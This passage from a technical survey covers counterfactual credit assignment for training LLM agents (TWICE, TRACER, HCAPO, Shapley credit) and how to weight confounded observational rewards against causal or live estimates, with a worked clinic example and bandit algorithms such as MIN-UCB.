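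### TWICE: the same luck with a different decision

CRR's reruns differ from the original episode in random sampling as well as in the action. After the alternative action, the model resamples all its later tokens, so it may phrase the next query differently or word a correct answer in a way the grader rejects. TWICE (twin-world credit estimation), which Surio and colleagues introduced in October 2026, removes much of this random variation.

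Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia, up to four times per question. It gets a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The search engine and the grader always return the same output for the same input, so all the randomness comes from how the model samples its tokens.

TWICE samples tokens with the Gumbel-max method, which uses one random number for each possible token. A formula generates these random numbers from a key, which consists of the episode, the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line. The program can therefore reproduce them whenever it needs to. To find the credit for turn 2, it does the following:

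1. It returns to the start of turn 2 and has the model write that turn again with new random numbers.
2. It runs the new search and adds the results to the context.
3. It continues from turn 3 with the random numbers of the original episode.
4. It subtracts the final reward of this twin episode from the original reward.

The keys keep the twins aligned when their turns differ in length. If the program numbered tokens consecutively instead, a query three tokens longer would change the random number for every later token. With consecutive numbering, the correlation between twins fell from 0.57 to 0.29, and the agent's score fell by 1.1 percentage points.

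Suppose, for illustration, that the original query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and the alternative 45%. If luck is independent between the two runs, the original succeeds and the rerun fails (credit +1) in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30% of cases, and the reverse happens (credit −1) in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20%. The average credit is 0.10, but two in five of the non-zero credits have the wrong sign. With perfectly matched twins, any luck that is good enough for the worse query is also good enough for the better one, so the credit is +1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average stays at 0.10, while the variance falls from 0.495 to 0.09.

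If the twins drift apart, the percentages move back towards 30 and 20, but the average does not change. Taken alone, each twin is an ordinary episode under the policy, because the random numbers for turn 3 onwards had no influence on anything before it and no key occurs twice in an episode. The twin's average reward is therefore V(s), and

average credit = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

As with counterfactual world models, the pairing of outcomes affects only the noise, which depends on the correlation ρ between twins:

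Var(twin credit) = (1 − ρ) × Var(credit with independent luck)

The correlation was highest (0.72) for decisions that hardly mattered, where luck would otherwise hide the effect, and fell to 0.21 for those that mattered most.

TWICE reruns only some turns to save computing. It more often chooses turns where the rerun takes little computing and the outcomes are likely to differ. It then divides each credit by the probability of choosing that turn, as in importance sampling, to keep the average correct.

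The table shows average exact-match scores on seven question-answering benchmarks for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. AT²PO compares branches that share a beginning, and VinePPO estimates the agent's chance of success at each turn from independent reruns.

| Method | Exact match, 3B | Exact match, 7B | Tokens generated (GRPO = 1) | Wrong-sign credit, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 | 31.8% |
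| GRPO, twice as many episodes | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 | – |
| AT²PO | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0 | – |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2 | 18.6% |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 | 21.7% |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 | 6.9% |

Wrong-sign credit fell from 21.7% to 6.9% partly because ties were more frequent, and a credit of zero does not count as wrong. In training, 71% of TWICE's pairs tied, 7% had the wrong sign and 22% had the right sign. For CRR, 48% tied, 22% were wrong and 30% were right. TWICE therefore gives non-zero credit less often, but about three in four of its non-zero credits have the right sign, compared with fewer than three in five for CRR.

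Sharing random numbers accounts for only part of TWICE's gain over GRPO. When Surio and colleagues used independent random numbers and left the rest of TWICE unchanged, the 3B model scored 41.2%. Of the 5.3 points gained, 3.8 therefore came from rerunning well-chosen turns and 1.5 from sharing random numbers.

TWICE's main limit is that its tools must return the same results when rerun. A fixed collection of documents, sandboxed code or a simulator meets this requirement, but live web search requires caching. Random variation in the tools only adds noise. When Surio and colleagues replaced each retrieved passage with a probability of 0.3, the correlation fell to 0.36, but TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. Lasting changes are more serious because they bias the credit, no matter how well the random numbers match. For example, if the original episode books the last seat on a flight, the twin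 will find the flight full. The experiments also used at most eight searches per episode, and longer episodes give twins more time to diverge.

### Predicting what a rerun would show

*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned outcome model. Its agent answers business questions from company data, and tool output gradually fills the agent's context. A small separate policy learns how much of each output to keep, while the agent stays the same. If the policy cuts too much, the agent may have to run a tool again.

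The outcome model learns from past episodes to predict repeat calls and total token use from the share of each output that the policy kept. For each output, TRACER compares the prediction for the actual choice with the prediction for keeping that output in full:

credit = value of the tokens saved − predicted extra cost later

This credit reflects causal effects only to the extent that the outcome model captures them, and Lin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee that it does. They checked the model's predictions against real reruns that kept one output in full. The predicted and measured effects had the same sign in 84% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Random variation in the policy's choices helps the model separate causation from correlation, but the model does not receive some of the policy's inputs, such as how full the context is. If a fuller context leads to both heavier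 cuts and more repeat calls, it confounds the model's estimate of how cuts affect repeat calls.

Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, relies on the language model's own guess. It builds on hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that is more common in successful episodes than in general must therefore raise the chance of success. For an agent that learns from its own actions, this ratio is a causal quantity. To approximate it, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the prompt and scores each action the agent took by the probability the model now assigns to it. It then divides each score by the episode's average score, rather than by π(a | s), and keeps the result between 0.8 and 1.2.

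These approximations weaken the causal claim. The model's estimate may reflect how plausible an action seems in hindsight rather than how often its own policy takes that action when it succeeds. An obvious step that the agent would have taken anyway has a true ratio of 1, but its high probability gives it a high score. HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the final reward, which is zero after a failure, so it cannot identify the good search in a failed attempt.

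On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. But GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical states and uses no hindsight, reached 90.8%, so the result is weak evidence that the model's guesses identify causes. The extra pass through the model took 8.3% of the training time. *GraphHCA* (2026) proposes a closed-form alternative.

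Khandoga and colleagues also use the model's own probabilities. They mask one calculation in a solution, measure how far the probability of the final answer falls, and give important calculations more weight in training. Masking is a real intervention on the text the model reads, but the rest of the solution stays fixed, so it does not show what the model would have written instead. The method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points in three models. Giving the important calculations less weight lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points.

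### Steps that matter only together

Changing one decision at a time can misstate credit when decisions depend on each other. Suppose that fixing a bug takes two correct edits, that the agent gets each right half the time, and that in one episode it gets both right. Replacing either edit with a fresh attempt would lower the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, so each edit would get a credit of 0.5, for a total of 1. But replacing both would lower the expected reward to 0.25, so together they contributed only 0.75.

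In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each action's contribution over every possible order of replacing the actions. An edit contributes 0.5 if replaced first and 0.25 if replaced second, so each edit gets 0.375 and the total is 0.75.

They prove that training on these credits preserves the best policy and that actions with no effect get no credit. An episode with T actions has 2^T sets of actions to replace, so their algorithm uses a sample. It performed well in three small simulated environments, but they did not test it on language models. Shapley values are less necessary for a policy gradient, which uses the average advantage of each action in its own state. Single-action comparisons estimate that average correctly even when the credits within an episode add up to too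 much. Shapley values are more useful for explaining how several actions produced a single result.

### Adding causal credit to the observed reward

TWICE combines its twin credit with the ordinary GRPO advantage. Every token in a turn gets

A = A(GRPO) + ω × (twin credit) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the non-zero twin credits in the batch and ω is 1. This is a blended target, but a fairly safe one. Apart from rescaling, both parts estimate the same policy gradient, so ω affects the noise and the size of the update more than which policy the agent learns.

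The 3B model scored 37.4% with the GRPO part alone, 41.7% with twin credit alone and 42.7% with both. Surio and colleagues do not report other weightings of the two. The GRPO part mainly gives credit to turns without a rerun, which would otherwise get none in that update.

HCAPO uses the same kind of sum, with the hindsight score in place of twin credit, and Tan and colleagues tested several values of the weight ω. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with ω = 0, 79.7% with 0.2, 84.4% with 0.5 and 87.0% with 1. They tried nothing higher, so the best weight may be above 1. However, the gain from 0.5 to 1 is smaller than the variation between training runs, and a larger ω also makes the update larger. In HCAPO, the observed part of the sum protects against wrong hindsight scores, because a successful episode still counts in favour of its actions. The method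 also ignores negative hindsight signals in successful episodes.

TRACER adds its model's credit to two measured quantities:

weight for an output = 0.5 × A − P/k + β × (model credit)

A is the advantage of the whole episode, P is the measured penalty for repeat calls, and k is the number of outputs that share it. For the first 20 of 100 training episodes, β is 0 because the outcome model has too little data. β then rises to 1 over the next ten. Lin and colleagues compared training with and without the model's credit. Including the credit raised the agent's success rate by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how the system shortened the outputs, and cut token use in successful episodes by 3% to 5%. They did not test final values of β between 0 and 1, so it is unclear whether full weight is best.

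The measured penalty applies to repeat calls even when the outcome model fails to predict them, but it cannot correct the model's credit when that is assigned to the wrong output. Suppose the agent makes three calls where two would be normal, and five outputs share the penalty. With TRACER's settings, the penalty P is 0.1, so each output loses 0.02. The model's credit subtracts another 0.1 from the output it identifies as the cause of the repeat call. If it identifies the wrong one, that output loses 0.12 in total, while the output that caused the call loses only 0.02.

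## Mixing observed and causally estimated rewards: bias, variance and ranking

The two signals that TWICE adds together point towards the same policy. With confounded records, the observed reward and the causal estimate settle on different numbers, so the weight between them can decide which action the agent learns. The blended target is

target = (1 − λ) × observed reward + λ × causal estimate

At λ = 0 the agent learns only from the observed rewards, and at λ = 1 it learns only from the causal estimate. In a problem with many steps, the blended reward replaces r in the Q-learning target. Unlike a shaping reward, it can change which policy is best.

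### The weight at which the ranking flips

In the clinic's records, treatment appears to lower the recovery rate by 0.10, but it really raises it by 0.20. If the causal estimate is exact, the agent learns an effect of

(1 − λ) × (−0.10) + λ × 0.20 = −0.10 + 0.30λ

This is positive only if λ is above 1/3. At λ = 0.25 the agent values treating at 0.54 and not treating at 0.56, so it treats nobody and 45% of patients recover. At λ = 0.5 the values are 0.575 and 0.525, so it treats everybody and 65% recover. Raising λ further makes the values more accurate but doesn't increase the recovery rate.

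More generally, suppose the observed effect is −o and the causal estimate is +c. The blend then has the sign of the causal estimate only if

λ > o / (o + c)

A model that gets the sign of the effect right but underestimates its size therefore needs a larger weight. If the clinic's model estimates +0.05, λ must exceed 0.10/0.15 = 2/3. For the estimate that adjusts for the nurse's note, +0.06, λ must exceed 0.63.

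More records of the same kind don't help. If b is the bias of the observed effect and m is the bias of the causal estimate, the bias of the blend is

(1 − λ)b + λm

In the clinic, b is −0.10 − 0.20 = −0.30. With an exact causal estimate and λ = 0.5, the agent underestimates the effect by 0.15, however many patients it learns from. Any fixed λ below 1 leaves some bias. In the clinic with monthly visits, where γ is 0.9, the agent would value always treating at 5.75 and never treating at 5.25, while the true values are 6.5 and 4.5. It would still choose correctly, but it would undervalue treating and overvalue not treating.

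If the causal estimate also has errors, they might cancel those in the records. A model that overestimates the effect by 0.10 would give exactly the right answer at λ = 0.75. But if both errors have the same sign, as with the model that estimates +0.05, no weight between 0 and 1 gives the right answer. That model would require λ = 2, which extrapolates past the causal estimate, away from the records.

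### The weight with the smallest error

So far, blending has only done harm, because an exact causal estimate needs no help from confounded records. The case for blending is that causal estimates are often noisy. Let w be the variance of the observed effect and v the variance of the causal estimate. If their errors are independent, the average squared error of the blend is

[(1 − λ)b + λm]² + (1 − λ)²w + λ²v

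The first term is the squared bias and the other two are the variance. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

(m − b)[(1 − λ)b + λm] − (1 − λ)w + λv = 0

and solving for λ gives the weight with the smallest error:

λ* = (b² − bm + w) / ((b − m)² + v + w)

The causal estimate gets more weight when the records are badly biased, and less when it is itself noisy.

Suppose the clinic has treatment records for many thousands of patients but noted the drug supply, its instrument, for only about 100 of them. The observed effect then has almost no noise, so w is about 0. The instrument gives an estimate with little bias but a standard deviation of about 0.5, because the supply changes the treatment of only one patient in five. With b = −0.30, m = 0, w = 0 and v = 0.25,

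λ* = 0.09 / 0.34 ≈ 0.26

and the average blended effect is −0.10 + 0.30 × 0.26 ≈ −0.02. The weight with the smallest error favours the wrong action.

The table shows the results for other weights if the noise follows a normal distribution. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. The last column assumes that the clinic noted the supply for 100 times as many patients, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.05.

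| λ | Average blended effect | Typical error | Chance of choosing treatment | Same, with 100 times the supply data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 58% | 98% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 63% | over 99% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 66% | over 99% |

The causal estimate alone has almost twice the typical error of the best blend, but it leads to the right action more often. Squared error measures the distance from 0.20, while the decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below zero. Mixing in the records shifts every estimate towards the wrong side of zero.

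A weight of 0.26 also becomes a worse choice as the supply data accumulate. With little data, noise sometimes pushes the blend above zero, but this seldom happens as the data grow, and the agent then almost always withholds treatment. The best weight for the larger data set is 0.97, so a designer who tunes λ early and keeps it fixed can end up with a worse policy.

Weaker confounding would reverse this advice. If the doctors treated 55% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones, the observed effect would be +0.15. The best blend would put 99% of the weight on the records and would almost always rank treatment higher, while the noisy causal estimate alone would still do so only 66% of the time. Blending improves the decision when confounding is too weak to reverse the ranking, but a designer seldom knows whether that is the case.

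A learning algorithm makes it easy to choose the wrong λ*, because each update uses one patient's reward, which is much noisier than an average over the records. For treated patients, that reward has a variance of 0.25 and a bias of −0.15. The error in the instrument's estimate splits evenly between the two actions, so the causal estimate of the reward for treating has a variance of 0.0625. The formula then gives λ* = 0.81. But over many small updates the noise in individual rewards averages out, while the error in the causal estimate does not. For the value the agent settles on, w is therefore close to zero and λ* is 0.26 again. The larger weight would happen to suit this clinic better, but not because individual rewards are noisy.

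### Choosing a weight when the bias is unknown

The formula requires b, which is normally unknown. A designer who knew b could subtract it from the observed effect instead of blending the two estimates. The only direct evidence on b is the gap between them, which is at least as noisy as the causal estimate.

Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study what happens if we use the gap anyway. They assume that one estimate is unbiased (m = 0) and put the squared gap in place of b². For independent estimates, with o and c now standing for the observed effect and the causal estimate, signs included, the weight becomes

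λ = 1 − v / ((o − c)² + v + w)

If the clinic's instrument gives 0.20, the gap is 0.30 and λ is 0.26. If it gives 0.70, the gap is 0.80 and λ is 0.72. With supply data on 100 patients, this adaptive weight would lead to choosing treatment 48% of the time, little better than the fixed weight of 0.26. With 100 times as much data, it would correct the mistake, leading to treatment over 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the fixed weight.

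No rule for combining the estimates can beat the unbiased estimate alone at every level of bias, so Oberst and colleagues plot each rule's error against the bias. In their main simulation, where the two estimates have equal variance, their rule improves on the unbiased estimate until the bias reaches about two standard errors. Most of the rules they compare do worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to add substantial error but still hard to detect. For larger biases, their rule ignores the biased estimate. If the variances are known and the estimates are independent, the rule's average squared error is at most 2.25 times that of the unbiased estimate. If the weight is instead fixed on the assumption that there is no bias, the error grows indefinitely with the bias.

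Another simulation included a trial of blood-pressure targets with 9,361 patients and 100,000 confounded records, with chronic kidney disease as the hidden confounder. Blending reduced the error as long as the disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7, and made little difference beyond that. In the clinic, severity multiplies the odds of treatment by 16.

In *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) choose the weight by testing candidates on experimental data. They split the experiment into five parts, hold out one, and blend the other four with the observational records at each candidate weight. They repeat this for each part and keep the weight whose blends come closest to the held-out results. The test has to use experimental data because a test on confounded records would favour whichever weight reproduced the confounding.

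Their main example is a job-training programme from the 1970s whose records are as misleading as the clinic's. In a randomised trial, 185 people received training and 260 did not, and training raised annual earnings by about $1,800. If 2,490 people from a national survey replace the trial's control group, training appears to lower earnings by $15,200, because the people in the survey were much better off to begin with. A fixed weighted average of these two estimates has the right sign only if the trial gets more than 89% of the weight. Pooling the two control groups weights them by size, so the trial's controls get 9% of the weight and the estimate is −$13,598.

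Cross-validation gave the trial almost all the weight when the estimates used no information about the participants. After adjustment for recorded characteristics, the survey became more useful and its average weight rose to 0.77. In all 48 combinations of control group and adjustment, the method came closer to the trial's result than the survey did, and in 30 it came closer than pooling. This comparison slightly favors the method, because the method uses the same trial result it is judged against. In simulations with only 50 experimental observations and an extreme bias, the method occasionally gave the biased data a small weight, which was enough to cause a very large error. The method selects for a small squared error, so it does not remove the conflict between accuracy and ranking.

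### Sharing strength between groups

An agent usually has to estimate effects in many states at once. Statisticians have known since the 1950s that shrinkage, which pulls several noisy estimates towards some other set of values, can lower their total error even if those values are wrong. Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, pull experimental estimates for several groups of patients towards the observational ones. With equally important groups, the shared blending weight is

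λ = 1 − Σ vₖ / Σ (oₖ − cₖ)²

Here cₖ is the experimental estimate for group k, vₖ is its variance and oₖ is the observational estimate. Negative values of λ are set to zero. If the two sets of estimates differ by far more than experimental noise can explain, λ is close to 1 and the observational data get very little weight.

Without the cut-off at zero, this estimator provably has a lower total error than the experiment alone, whatever the bias, as long as no group accounts for more than a quarter of the total variance. This condition requires at least four groups. The proof also assumes that the true effect in each group is the same in both data sets.

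Blending can bring very little gain when the records are not first adjusted for confounding. In simulations by Rosenman and colleagues with 1,000 trial patients and 10,000 confounded records, shrinkage lowered the total squared error by about 1% with six groups and 5% with twenty. After they adjusted the records for the measured confounders, which removed much but not all of the bias, the reductions rose to about 25% and 40%.

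Blending can reduce total error and still lead to the wrong decision in one group. For example, a treatment might have an effect of 0.20 in each of five groups, while the records are right about four groups but show −0.10 for the fifth. If each experimental estimate has a variance of 0.04, total expected squared error is lowest when the experimental estimates get a shared weight of 0.09/0.29 = 0.31. Blending then reduces that error from 0.20, with the experimental estimates alone, to 0.06, but the average blended effect in the fifth group is −0.01. The experimental weight is too low for that group because it is calculated across all five, and the records are accurate in the other four.

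*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) adds a step that pulls the blended estimates towards zero. This can reduce the error further, but it does not change the sign of an effect, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

### Why doubly robust estimation does not remove hidden confounding

Doubly robust estimation also combines a model with observed rewards, but it does not average them. It starts with the model's prediction and adds a correction based on the model's errors in the records. For a policy that always takes action a, the estimate is the average over all records of

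r̂(s, a) + [1 / μ(a | s)] × (r − r̂(s, a))

The second part applies only to records in which the behaviour policy took a, and 1/μ(a | s) is their importance-sampling weight.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the treatment probabilities are right. Suppose the clinic recorded severity and knew how often its doctors treated severe and mild cases, but had a poor model that predicted a recovery rate of 0.50 for every treated patient. Treated patients actually recover at a rate of 0.40 if their case is severe and 0.90 if it is mild, so the corrections are −0.10 and +0.40. The corrected rates average to 0.65, the true interventional reward.

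Now hide severity again and give the method a perfect causal estimate, 0.65. Half of the patients received treatment, and 50% of those recovered. The calculation becomes

0.65 + (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.50 − 0.65) = 0.50

The doubly robust estimate for not treating is 0.45 + (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.60. The estimated effect is −0.10, the same as in the raw records. Any other prediction in place of 0.65 would also have cancelled out. The correction attributes every difference between the model and the records to model error, so in the clinic doubly robust estimation is equivalent to a blend with λ = 0.

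The guarantee assumes that, given the recorded context and history, the choice of action is unrelated to the rewards that the different actions would bring. Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*. Yang and colleagues warn that standard doubly robust estimators fail when hidden confounders and a wrong outcome model occur together. In the clinic, the hidden confounder alone makes the estimate wrong, even when the causal model is right.

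If the model learned from the same confounded records, the choice of λ makes no difference either. A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone only reproduces the observed averages, so the blended effect is

(1 − λ) × (−0.10) + λ × (−0.10) = −0.10

for every λ. With a neural network and limited data, the results would still vary somewhat with λ, because the model smooths out noise. A designer could mistake that improvement for a causal correction. The blend can reduce confounding only if the causal estimate contains something that the observed averages lack, such as a recorded confounder, an instrument or experimental data.

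When there are no hidden confounders, doubly robust estimation can correct a bias that arises even in data an agent collects itself. If an action's early rewards are unluckily low, a bandit algorithm tries it less often, so the bad luck takes longer to average out than good luck would. Simple averages of the recorded rewards therefore tend to be too low. The doubly robust estimate avoids this bias but becomes very noisy for actions that the algorithm has nearly stopped taking. Zhan and colleagues reduce the noise by giving less weight to records from periods when the algorithm rarely took the actions being evaluated. In tests on 86 data sets, this lowered the typical error on most of them and halved it on many. Because the method only reweights the records, it cannot correct a bias that they all share.

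### Continuous adaptive blending

Most research on blends in machine learning concerns this kind of noise. Su, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *CAB*, blend a reward model with importance-weighted rewards, using a different weight for each action in each state. Their name for the method is continuous adaptive blending. With π for the new policy, μ for the behaviour policy and M for a limit set by the designer, the model's share is

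λ(s, a) = 1 − min(M × μ(a | s) / π(a | s), 1)

The observed reward gets the rest of the weight. For example, if the new policy always takes an action that the behaviour policy took 5% of the time, importance sampling would count each reward for that action 20 times. With M = 5, CAB counts it 5 times and gives the model the remaining three-quarters of the weight. If the behaviour policy took the action at least 20% of the time, the model gets no weight.

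The tests include a fixed blend, which Su and colleagues call static blending. They turned classification data sets into bandit problems, in which the learner chooses a label and finds out only whether that label was right. They also tested the ranking of search results. Lower figures are better. They are error rates, except in the last column, which shows the average position of the relevant results.

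| Learning signal | Letter | Optdigits | Satimage | Pendigits | Yahoo search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted rewards | 89.7% | 7.0% | 32.7% | 27.5% | 11.17 |
| Reward model | 63.7% | 6.5% | 30.8% | 11.3% | 11.25 |
| Doubly robust | 68.5% | 4.7% | 27.6% | 11.9% | – |
| Fixed blend | 60.9% | 4.6% | 24.8% | 9.5% | 10.98 |
| CAB | 57.4% | 4.5% | 24.4% | 9.2% | 10.83 |

The fixed blend beat both of its components on every data set, and CAB did slightly better than the blend. A fixed weight, tuned separately for each data set, therefore provided most of the improvement.

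The fixed blend did badly on real data from Amazon Music, where the behaviour policy had stopped taking two-thirds of the available actions. Importance sampling cannot estimate the reward of an action that never occurs in the records, but a fixed blend gives it the same weight for every action. For actions missing from the records, CAB uses only the model's estimate. For most settings of M, CAB's estimates were closer than the fixed blend's to the results of a live test.

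These results do not carry over to confounded records, where the observed rewards are biased. The CAB experiments had no hidden factors, so the importance-weighted rewards were noisy but right on average, while the model was stable but biased. In the clinic, the observed rewards are stable but biased, and the causal estimate may be right but noisy. CAB shifts weight to the model where the behaviour policy rarely took an action, but the rarity of an action does not indicate how strongly a hidden factor influenced the choice.

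In the clinic's records, the doctors appear to treat each patient with a probability of 0.5. When CAB evaluates treating everyone or no one, it therefore gives the causal estimate a weight of 1 − M/2 for both actions. Even with an exact causal estimate, it ranks treatment first only if M is below 4/3. If M is 2 or more, the causal estimate has no weight.

### Shrinking the correction

Doubly robust estimates become noisy when the behaviour policy rarely took an action, because the method then multiplies the model's errors by a large number. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, replace the importance weight, which they call w, with a smaller one. To avoid confusion with the variance w above, write c for the original weight and ĉ for the smaller one. They derive two formulas:

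ĉ = min(c, κ)

ĉ = κc / (c² + κ)

At κ = 0, both formulas leave only the model's prediction, and as κ grows, they approach the ordinary doubly robust estimate. The first formula cuts off large weights and requires no assumption about the model's quality. The second relies on a good model and reduces the largest weights most. With κ = 100, it reduces weights of 2 and 50 to the same value, 1.9.

In the clinic c is 2, and the shrunken estimate for treating everyone works out as

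(1 − ĉ/2) × causal estimate + (ĉ/2) × 0.50

This is the usual blend with λ = 1 − ĉ/2, so shrinking the correction to reduce noise still allows a good causal estimate to influence the reward.

But the procedure for choosing κ would undo this. It estimates the bias and variance of each candidate from the records and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. One of its bias estimates is the gap between the candidate and the full doubly robust estimate, which is unbiased if there is no hidden confounding. In the clinic example, this gap makes the correct value of 0.65 appear to have a bias of 0.15. With enough records, the variance becomes negligible and the procedure chooses the full correction, which gives 0.50 because it removes the part of the causal estimate that corrects the confounding.

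The procedure works well when no variables are hidden. Su and colleagues tested it in 108 conditions, combining nine data sets, six behaviour policies and rewards with or without noise. The version that used plain estimates of the bias was usually more accurate than existing methods. A more cautious version, which added twice the standard error to each bias estimate, did best with noise-free rewards but much worse with noisy ones. Of the two formulas for ĉ, the cut-off was significantly more accurate in 58 conditions and the gradual formula in 28 when the standard reward model was used. With no reward model, the gradual formula was significantly more accurate in 51 conditions and the cut-off in 21.

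### Evidence on fixed blends under confounding

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a fixed blend of observed rewards and causal estimates while varying the strength of the confounding, so the evidence is indirect. Oberst and colleagues vary the bias, but they estimate a single number rather than train an agent. Yang and colleagues do the same in their simulations and find that blending helps over a narrower range of biases as the experiment grows. Their blend was the most accurate method up to a bias of about 0.5 with 50 experimental observations, but only up to about 0.1 with 1,000. The CAB tests train policies on a fixed blend and the HCAPO tests compare different weights, but neither include hidden confounders.

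We can at least calculate what such an experiment should find for the clinic. As before, the doctors treat a share p of severe cases and 1 − p of mild ones. The table shows how high p can go before an agent with unlimited data stops choosing treatment.

| λ | Causal estimate exact (+0.20) | Causal estimate finds half the effect (+0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
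| 0.75 | no limit | 1.00 |

If the estimate is exact, any weight above 0.6 leads to the right action, however closely the doctors' choices follow severity. If the estimate finds only half the effect, the weight has to be at least 0.75. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, every weight leads to the right action, so an experiment with mild confounding could make all blends look equally good. An informative experiment would have to include confounding strong enough to reverse the ranking, and report both the action the agent chose and the error in its estimates.

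## Weighting confounded records against live experience

An agent that can also treat patients itself does not need a fixed weight. Its own results are free of confounding, so its live average for each action is a causal estimate that improves with every patient. The simplest way to use old records is to count them as if they were earlier live trials. With N records and n live trials of an action, the pooled average gives live experience a weight of

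λ = n / (n + N)

which rises towards 1 as the agent learns. A wrong ranking therefore corrects itself in the end, but this can take a long time. In the clinic, an agent that follows the higher pooled average treats nobody until the average for untreated patients has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50. With 500 untreated patients in the records, this takes 1,000 live patients, since (300 + 450)/1,500 = 0.50, and costs about 200 recoveries. With ten times as many records, it would need 10,000 patients and lose 2,000 recoveries.

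### When biased records still help

In *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2020) first correct the records for recorded confounders and then give them to a bandit algorithm. One such algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a margin to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the agent tries the action more, so the algorithm returns to actions it has rarely tried. Before each live decision, the algorithm makes "virtual plays", in which it picks an action and receives a reward drawn from the corrected records. When the records run out, it acts for real. The agent can therefore make many of its early mistakes without live consequences.

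In the paper's example, a company must choose whether to place an advertisement below a video or an image. In 400 old records, 8% of users click on the video placement and 6% on the image placement. But users who like videos click more often and see more advertisements below videos. Adjusting for this gives 6% for video and 8% for image, close to the true rates of 6% and 9%. Over 10,000 new users, a company that follows the raw averages loses about 226 clicks compared with always choosing the better placement. Using only the adjusted records loses 52 clicks, because the worse placement sometimes looks better by chance in only 400 records. A randomised test on the first 4,000 users loses 60, and the combined method loses about 6.

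Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when the correction fails. They gave two actions values of 0 and 0.5 and added a bias to the recorded rewards of the worse one. Over 500 live rounds, the combined method had the lowest regret (the reward lost compared with always taking the best action) when the bias was 0 or 0.3. When the bias was 0.9, online learning alone did best, and adding more records made the combined method worse.

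Their theory explains the difference. Let Δ be the true gap between the best action and a worse one, and let δ\* and δ be the biases in the records for those two actions. Records lower the bound on regret if

δ − δ\* < Δ

for every worse action, which means that the records still rank the best action first. A bias of 0.3 meets this condition because it is smaller than the gap of 0.5, and a bias of 0.9 does not. Nor do the clinic's records, in which the two biases differ by 0.30 while the true gap is only 0.20.

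### Two confidence limits

An agent does not know in advance which case it is in. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, propose an algorithm called MIN-UCB that decides separately for each action, at every step, whether to use the records. It computes two upper limits on the action's value:

live limit = live average + c/√n

pooled limit = pooled average + c/√(n + N) + V × N/(n + N)

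The factor c grows slowly with time. The designer supplies V, which must be at least as large as the bias in the records for that action. UCB uses the first limit. The second limit has a smaller margin for random error because it uses more data, but it adds a margin for bias in proportion to the records' share of the data.

For each action, MIN-UCB takes the lower of the two limits, and it chooses the action for which this value is highest. Both limits are very likely to be above the true value, so the lower one is tighter and still very likely to be valid. Suppose c = 2 and an action has 100 live trials and 300 records, both averaging 0.50. The live limit is 0.70 and the pooled limit is 0.60 + 0.75V, so the records lower the limit only if V is below about 0.13.

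Plain UCB has a regret of order log T/Δ for each worse action over T live rounds. MIN-UCB reduces this, up to constant factors, to

log T/Δ − NΔ × max(1 − ω/Δ, 0)²

where ω = V + (average in the records − true live average). If ω is at least Δ, the saving is zero and the guarantee is the same as for UCB. Cheung and Lyu also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other reliable algorithm with the same V can do much better.

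The direction of the bias matters as well as its size, because records that underrate a bad action help the agent drop it sooner. In the clinic, the smallest valid V for not treating is 0.15, and the records are 0.15 too high, so ω is 0.30. This exceeds the gap of 0.20, so the records don't help, even though the designer has supplied the exact size of the bias. Suppose the doctors had instead treated 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. The untreated average in the records would then be 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. With the same V, ω would be 0, and the records would help as much as unbiased ones.

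A second guarantee covers the worst case over all possible gaps. For K actions, records can improve on UCB's regret of about √(KT) only if V is small compared with √(K/T). With two actions and 10,000 live rounds, √(K/T) is 0.014, about a tenth of the bias in the clinic.

In simulations with four actions, MIN-UCB did well when V was small and matched UCB when V was large. An algorithm that always used the pooled limit did worse as V grew.

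### Why live data cannot supply the bias bound

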